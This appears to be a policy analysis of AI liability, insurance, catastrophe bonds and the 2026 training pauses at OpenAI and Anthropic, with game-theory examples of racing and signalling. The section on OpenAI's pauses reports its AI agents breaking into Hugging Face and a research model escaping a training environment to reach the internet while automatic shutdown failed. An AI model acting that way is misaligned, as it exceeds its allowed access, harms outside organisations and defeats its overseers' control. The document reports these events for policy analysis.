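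For AI developers, the liability cap would be the worst part of the nuclear scheme to copy. Anthropic's shareholders could now lose up to $1.5 trillion. A law that limited developers' total liability to $16 billion would protect them from almost all of the legal claims after a great disaster, and would reduce the share of the costs the company bears just as its systems became more dangerous. Weil proposes borrowing the shared payments but giving developers no legal immunity. Trout favours two other features of nuclear law: liability without fault, and a rule that sends all claims to one party, which would settle whether developers or users should pay.

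Allen doubts that the nuclear precedent fits AI. Reactors are at known sites, a single agency monitors them, and an accident happens in one place. A flaw in a popular AI model could cause losses at thousands of businesses at once, with no common regulator. This is a serious objection to a scheme that covers every business using AI. It is a weaker objection to one that covers the companies building frontier models, because there are far fewer of them than there are reactors.

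### Insurers that will not sell and disasters nobody has seen

Insurers are leaving the market. Allen reports that more than 60 of them applied in 2026 to exclude AI from their policies, and that state officials have approved more than 80% of such requests. One insurer proposed to reject any claim that involved "any actual or alleged use" of AI. Specialist policies exist, but they cover at most $25–50 million per customer. OpenAI reportedly has about $300 million of cover, far below the $20 billion that Trout thought a developer might be able to assemble.

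Insurers normally rely on their customers having accidents at different times. If thousands of businesses use the same model, one defect could produce thousands of claims on the same day. Insurers also know much less than their customers about how those customers use AI. Restricted access to models makes this worse. Underwriters could not properly examine Anthropic's Mythos, for example, because the company limited access for safety reasons.

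Allen mainly worries that businesses will not adopt AI if they cannot insure it. Insurers have often acted as regulators by requiring sprinklers or safer cars in return for cover, but many now simply refuse to cover AI. This may reduce AI companies' sales, but it gives them little reason to be careful, because a blanket exclusion treats the safest and most reckless developers alike. Allen proposes common standards, shared data on incidents, and a federal guarantee for the largest losses. A guarantee would help businesses that use AI find cover. But if developers did not pay for it, it would also reduce the share of losses they bear, much as deposit insurance did for the thrifts.

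Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026), in *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, think insurers could offer businesses billions of dollars of cover for AI agents by 2030 if the industry works together, but that catastrophes need other arrangements, such as a mutual insurer for developers or catastrophe bonds. Buyers of a catastrophe bond earn interest but lose their money if a specified disaster happens. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026) recommends these bonds for losses too large for insurers to cover, and argues that they could push companies towards tougher safety standards. Investors would demand more interest from a company they considered dangerous, so its costs would rise before any disaster. But OpenAI expects to have its automated researcher in 2028, so developers may make their most important decisions before this market exists.

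*We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster* (Carpenter, Douplitzky-Lunati and Purohit, 2026) proposes a cheaper exercise that could begin sooner, in which the government would ask insurers to estimate what hypothetical AI disasters would cost. The US Treasury has run a similar exercise for terrorist attacks since 2016, and most insurers have been required to take part since 2017. In the 2026 scenario, terrorists crash a fuel-laden cargo plane into data centres in Virginia while a cyberattack disables a large cloud provider. An earlier scenario, an attack on nuclear power plants, produced an estimate of more than $240 billion. The terrorism programme costs $4–7 million a year.

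The proposal builds on *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025), which argues that analysts tend to infer future risks from past ones and so miss new kinds of disaster. Writing detailed scenarios before putting figures on them is meant to correct this. Carpenter's 2026 article adds that scenarios can help identify precautions even if the estimated losses are inaccurate.

This exercise would not require anyone to pay for a disaster, and insurers would estimate a disaster's cost but not its probability. It would not change a developer's incentives by itself. But insurers could do it before any accident happens, and one scenario could be a developer that deploys a system after its promised safety tool has failed to arrive. Published estimates for that case would help an insurer set a premium, help a court apply Weil's formula, and make it harder for a company to say later that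 nobody could have foreseen the cost.

### Whether premiums would make anyone safer

Insurers covered satellite launches before they had past claims to base a price on, and commercial nuclear reactors before any of them had melted down. Weil argues that an insurer only needs a price at which it is willing to take the risk, not the exact probability of an accident. It can charge more when it is unsure, which would give developers a reason to make their systems easier to examine.

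Cyber insurance, the closest precedent, is less encouraging. Insurers have sold it since the 1990s, and *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* (Schwarcz and Wolff, 2025) draws its lessons from that experience. Trout summarises evidence from several industries, gathered by critics of regulation by insurance, that insurers have failed to control moral hazard, failed to coordinate, and underpriced risks to gain customers. Some have even encouraged companies to comply superficially or hide information to avoid liability.

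Allen reads the history of cyber insurance differently, arguing that insurers' requirements determined what companies did in practice, while Congress debated cybersecurity for decades and passed only narrow laws. Both accounts could be true, because a company may meet all of its insurer's requirements and still be easy to hack. Deciding between them would require comparing breaches at insured companies with breaches at similar uninsured ones. For AI, insurers would also have to keep up with a technology that changes much faster. Trout, Koyejo and colleagues note that the length of the tasks AI agents can complete doubles about every four months, so insurers can learn little about next year's risks from last year's claims.

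Developers may also treat paying a premium as permission to take the risk. Suppose a system has a one-in-1,000 chance of causing a $10 trillion disaster, and the law requires $100 billion of cover. The expected harm is $10 billion, but the insurer expects to pay only $100 million of it. A developer that paid a premium of about that size could say it had met its legal duty and paid for its risk, though it had paid for only about 1% of the expected harm. Weil concedes that premiums will not reflect the most extreme risks, because such a disaster would bankrupt the insurer too. He wants insurers to publish their risk assessments and face liability for false ones, and he would keep some public oversight of the dangers that no premium covers.

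He also expects precautions against insurable accidents to make uninsurable ones less likely. That is probably true of better security, containment and monitoring. But a developer can have all three and still deploy a misaligned system because its safety research was wrong, and an insurer that covers only smaller losses would have little reason to pay for better research.

A government that required insurance would also have to decide in advance what happens if no insurer will sell it. If enforced strictly, the requirement would then stop the developer from deploying, which is what an insurer's refusal is supposed to do. The developer would warn of lost jobs and foreign competition, and ask for an exemption. Thrift regulators faced similar pressure in the early 1980s and cut the minimum capital that thrifts had to hold. A developer that expects an exemption can keep waiting for a better safety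 tool without planning for the possibility that it never comes.

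## Pauses by Anthropic and OpenAI in 2026

OpenAI paused some of its training in August 2026 and again in September, and Anthropic then postponed its next large training run. No law required either company to stop, and each gave up time it could have used to get ahead of its rivals.

### OpenAI's two pauses

Two events led to the first pause, according to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). In July, the company's AI agents broke into Hugging Face. On 7 August, OpenAI decided that Astra, an unreleased model, might be "Critical" for cybersecurity, the higher of the two danger levels in its safety policy, the Preparedness Framework.

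OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. In reinforcement learning, a model practises tasks and earns rewards for success. When OpenAI announced the pause on 18 August, its largest planned run and many experiments with Astra were still on hold. Smaller training runs continued, and Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* that work on products for customers did too.

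Each experiment could resume once it met new security requirements, and OpenAI moved safety research to the more secure systems first. Before starting the largest run, it wanted more evidence that its models were aligned. Under a new rule for future runs, monitoring software should raise an alert within 30 minutes of detecting a serious problem, and staff should pause the run unless they can show within another 30 minutes that the alert is a false alarm.

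The new safeguards failed within five weeks. On 20 September a research model reached the internet from a training environment that was supposed to block access. According to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026), the monitoring software raised an alert within 15 minutes and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. The automatic shutdown then failed, and the run continued for another two and a half hours until someone stopped it by hand.

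In response, OpenAI suspended training and evaluation of its most capable models and stopped running them with tools. It said it would resume after confirming that its repairs worked and attacking its own systems to look for other weaknesses. It also abandoned training of the model that had escaped and planned a new run with better alignment. In *OpenAI pauses training a second time*, Kahn (2026) describes the episode as proof that the August upgrades were insufficient.

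OpenAI resumed training on 1 October. Three weeks later, the evaluators METR and Redwood Research reported several new vulnerabilities in its internal systems, according to KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access*. The company's own checks had therefore probably missed some. By November, when it published *Managing frontier AI risk*, OpenAI was training its frontier models without internet access and could halt a job's output within 35 seconds of an order.

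### Anthropic's delay

Anthropic delayed the start of pretraining, in which a model learns from a vast body of text, from November to January, according to *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), which the company's chief executive published on 30 November. Amodei wrote that no incident had prompted the delay. Anthropic had decided that its next models needed a higher standard of alignment and security than it could yet provide. It wanted to use the time to improve alignment and to protect the model's weights, the numbers a thief would need to run a copy.

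The delay covers pretraining, not all research, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Delays Pretraining for Next Frontier Model Until January* (2026), and it does not affect the models Anthropic already sells. Anthropic is also moving more than 100 technical employees from work on more capable models to safety projects, as Rojas (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*. Cotra hoped that companies would shift labour like this as AI research sped up.

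*Anthropic Delays Its Next AI Model by Six Weeks* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Anthropic will extend the delay if its progress by January is unsatisfactory. Because the company both sets the standard and decides whether it has met it, the condition for resuming is much harder for outsiders to check than the starting date.

### What the pauses cost and how much time they gained

OpenAI wrote that its new security standards had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research", but gave no total. Outside experts told Fortune that the computing power for investigating the Hugging Face attack probably cost $4–15 million, which excludes the cost of the pause itself. The new monitoring adds a continuing cost of 20%, but only to the model activity it monitors.

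A pause may also cost less than it appears to, because a company short of computing capacity can use some of the chips it saves on training to serve paying customers. OpenAI was short of capacity in early September, when so many people were using Astra that it stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT plan, as Siddiqui (2026) reports in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*.

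Anthropic's main cost probably comes from releasing its next model later. If that model would add a fifth to the company's revenue of $17 billion a quarter, a six-week delay would lose about $1.6 billion in sales. That is only about 0.1% of what the company was worth at its offering price. The one-fifth figure is a guess, and the loss would be greater if customers switched permanently to a rival.

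Investors do not seem to have been alarmed by Anthropic's decision to hold back. Parekh cites a Reuters report that the company's shares rose about 8% to $98.85 in early trading after the announcement. Other news may have contributed, and one morning's trading is weak evidence of the long-term cost.

The delay may gain very little time for everyone else. The AI Futures Project, whose scenario Gan used, estimated in December that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days, or about 6% of the six weeks. This is plausible because Anthropic and its rivals are continuing their other research. But Anthropic could still use the six weeks to make its next model safer, which the estimate doesn't measure. For example, better protection for the weights would be valuable even if the model arrived on the original date.

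### Why a costly pause is better evidence than a promise

Any company can say it cares about safety, so saying it proves little. Michael Spence's *Job Market Signaling* (1973) studies a similar problem, in which employers cannot see how productive applicants are. In his example, some workers are worth 1 to an employer and others 2. Education does not make anyone more productive, but *y* units of it cost less productive workers *y* and more productive workers *y*/2.

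Suppose employers pay 2 to anyone with at least *y*\* units of education and 1 to everyone else. Reaching *y*\* then raises a worker's pay by 1. The less productive workers won't study that much if *y*\* is above 1, and the more productive ones will if it is below 2. Between those values, employers can infer productivity from education, even though it taught nobody anything useful. A signal works if sending it isn't worthwhile for the people who would use it to mislead.

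A pause can work in the same way. Suppose a reputation for caution is worth 5 to an AI company. If a careful company loses 3 by delaying, because it values the safety work done in the meantime, and a careless one loses 8, only the careful company will delay. Amodei describes recruiting as one source of the reputation's value. When recruits choose Anthropic because of a safety practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, which then become more interested in that practice.

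But if the careless company had no training run ready to start, it might lose only 1 by announcing a delay, and it would announce one too. A commenter on *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) suggested that Anthropic might have just finished pretraining some models and been about to spend the time refining them anyway. Another commenter replied that someone inside the company would probably expose a sham. A third pointed to the researchers Anthropic was moving to safety work. Those moves are the better evidence, since a company that didn't want the safety work would lose a lot by giving up so many capability researchers.

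OpenAI's pauses are weaker evidence of concern for people outside the company, because a developer that cared only about its own losses might well have paused too. OpenAI's agents had attacked other organisations, the Senate was investigating, and another escape would have hurt the company. The pauses do show that OpenAI can interrupt its most important research when it has a strong enough reason.

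All three pauses were also much easier than the one a failure of automated alignment would require. OpenAI was repairing specific weaknesses in its security, and Anthropic set a provisional date for starting again. A developer still waiting for a reliable automated researcher might have nothing specific to repair and no restart date to give its investors. Mowshowitz (2026) observes in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing against its own interests and sometimes doesn't. A six-week delay is therefore a poor guide to what it would do if it needed to wait two years.

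### What would make a promise to stop binding

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists commitments that AI companies made well before 2026 to halt development if dangerous capabilities emerged before suitable protections were ready. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, for example, requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize the associated risks" if a model reaches the Critical level during development, whether or not the company plans to release it.

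OpenAI acted on this commitment in August. It could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level, so it slowed the model's development until it had the right safeguards, as Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports. OpenAI deserves credit for acting before it was certain. Astra was on the market about five weeks later. Without seeing the evidence behind the decision, outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI built the safeguards quickly or the standard was not very demanding.

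The commitment also left OpenAI a lot of discretion. An internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, but the company's leaders can reject its advice, subject to oversight by a board committee. By 18 August OpenAI was rewriting the framework because its models were approaching or reaching the thresholds, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). The new version may well be stricter, since OpenAI says it wants safeguards earlier in development, but the framework doesn't bind OpenAI if the company can rewrite it when the thresholds start to matter.

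In February 2026, Anthropic weakened its promise to pause training. Its first Responsible Scaling Policy, in 2023, committed the company to pause if its models became more dangerous than its protections could handle. The 2026 policy dropped the commitment to stop regardless of what rivals do. Amodei now calls a halt to AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", but adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely. Outsiders cannot see when the beliefs of Anthropic's leaders have changed, so they could not enforce this condition.

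A binding promise needs a trigger that outsiders can observe, such as a test result or a date, and someone independent to check whether the company has reached it. Anthropic has begun working with evaluators who have access similar to an employee's. METR and Redwood's discoveries at OpenAI show that such evaluators can find things a company has missed.

Finally, a developer must be worse off breaking the promise than keeping it. In the worked example, the developer that bears 5% of the harm gains 190 by deploying instead of holding back, so the expected penalty must be more than 190. Damage to its reputation is one penalty, but it may be too small to deter a company that expects the next system to make it enormously rich.

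Making stopping the default also helps. During its second pause, OpenAI proposed in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that companies should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Under such a rule, if a safety tool were late or unconvincing, the run would stop without anyone ordering it. The rule would not help if the documentation were convincing but wrong, which is the failure that worries Bowkis and colleagues.

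### How rivals reduce the value of waiting

A company that waits may lose customers to one that does not. Steven Grenadier showed in *Option Exercise Games* (2002) that competition rapidly erodes the value of waiting. Companies with many rivals invest almost as soon as a project is worth doing at all, although each would wait longer if it had no rivals.

Suppose two companies each have an AI system ready to launch, in a market worth 100. Launching now would cause expected harm of 30. If a company waits a year for a safety tool, the expected harm falls to 5 and the delay costs it another 5. Each company pays for all the harm its own system causes. A company without a rival would earn 70 by launching now and 90 by waiting, so it would wait.

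If both companies launch at the same time, each gets half the market. If one launches a year before the other, it gets 80 percent of the market and the other gets 20 percent. The table shows what a company earns after subtracting the costs of harm and delay.

| Company's choice | If its rival waits | If its rival launches now |
|---|---|---|
| Wait | 40 | 10 |
| Launch now | 50 | 20 |

Each company earns 10 more by launching now, whatever its rival does. Both therefore launch and earn 20 each, when they could have earned 40 each if both had waited. The expected harm from the two systems is 60 instead of 10.

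This is not moral hazard, because the companies bear the whole loss themselves. If each paid for only 5% of the harm, it would launch now even without a rival, because it would earn 98.5 instead of about 95 by waiting. Removing the competition would therefore not fix moral hazard, and full liability would not fix the pressure to compete. Together, the two problems make each other worse. A penalty of just over 10 for launching without the tool would persuade companies that pay for all their harm to wait, but companies that pay for 5% would need a penalty of about 34.

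Competition has this effect only if going first is valuable enough. If the first company to launch won less than 70 of the market, both would wait. Amodei calls six weeks a very substantial delay because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Anthropic's willingness to accept that delay suggests that it does not expect to lose the market in six weeks, particularly as OpenAI had also lost several weeks that autumn.

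A developer may also refuse to stop because it trusts itself more than its rivals. One commenter on Amodei's announcement illustrated this with rough numbers, giving AI an 80% chance of turning out well if Anthropic gets there first quickly and a 60% chance if someone else does. With those figures, stopping alone would be a bad bet even for someone who cared about everybody equally. But every developer can believe this about itself, and if they all do, none of them will stop.

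### Waiting together

Both companies in the example would gain from an agreement to wait if each could trust the other to keep it. Siddiqui reports that Altman told OpenAI staff in September that the company might coordinate a voluntary pause with its rivals, though they might find it hard to agree. A few days later, Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that commercial incentives could drive a race to the bottom, and he called for slower progress. Altman and Elon Musk responded favourably.

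Competition law makes such an agreement risky. On 18 September, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that their leaders' public support for a slowdown amounted to an illegal agreement between competitors (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*, September 2026). In the two-company example, an agreement to wait doubles each company's earnings and makes customers wait a year for the product, much as an ordinary cartel would. The companies would have to persuade a court that their agreement was different because it reduced harm.

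The lawsuit also discourages companies from announcing their intentions. A developer might be willing to wait if it knew that its rivals would, but the subscribers are suing over public statements of that kind. Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust exemption for safety talks, while Altman had said that safety work did not need to wait for one. Most of the antitrust experts the US Chamber of Commerce consulted for its *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators.

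Anthropic avoided this difficulty by delaying on its own. A law that slows every developer would also avoid it, since companies that obey the same law do not need an agreement. Amodei proposes legislation that would require risk assessments, testing and audits, and give outside evaluators access to companies. It would also limit how fast AI can improve itself and how fast the frontier advances. OpenAI plans to develop voluntary standards with other companies, with or without government support. It also wants international standards for deciding when development should slow or stop.

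Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, asks whether the industry should police itself, and points out that Amodei's company, Anthropic, is ahead of its competitors. A slowdown that held every company to the same pace would keep it there. That is a reason for someone else to write the rules, but it doesn't show that the rules would be bad. An American law would also leave Chinese developers free to continue, but Amodei thinks the United States is far enough ahead to take reasonable precautions, and Mowshowitz agrees.

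Amodei wants companies to be liable when they fail to take reasonable care, and opposes any law that would excuse them because they had followed safety regulations. This is narrower than the strict liability Weil wants. Amodei does not think liability is enough by itself, and Mowshowitz again agrees. The two-company example supports them, because both companies pay for all the harm they cause and still launch too soon.

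Anthropic has started to follow part of Amodei's proposal. It will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to help build the next one, but he wants the law to require everyone to wait 60 to 90 days. A company might act this way because it wants to wait longer but fears losing ground to its rivals, or because it expects the law never to pass. Observers could tell how much each kind of company minded the longer wait only if Congress required it.
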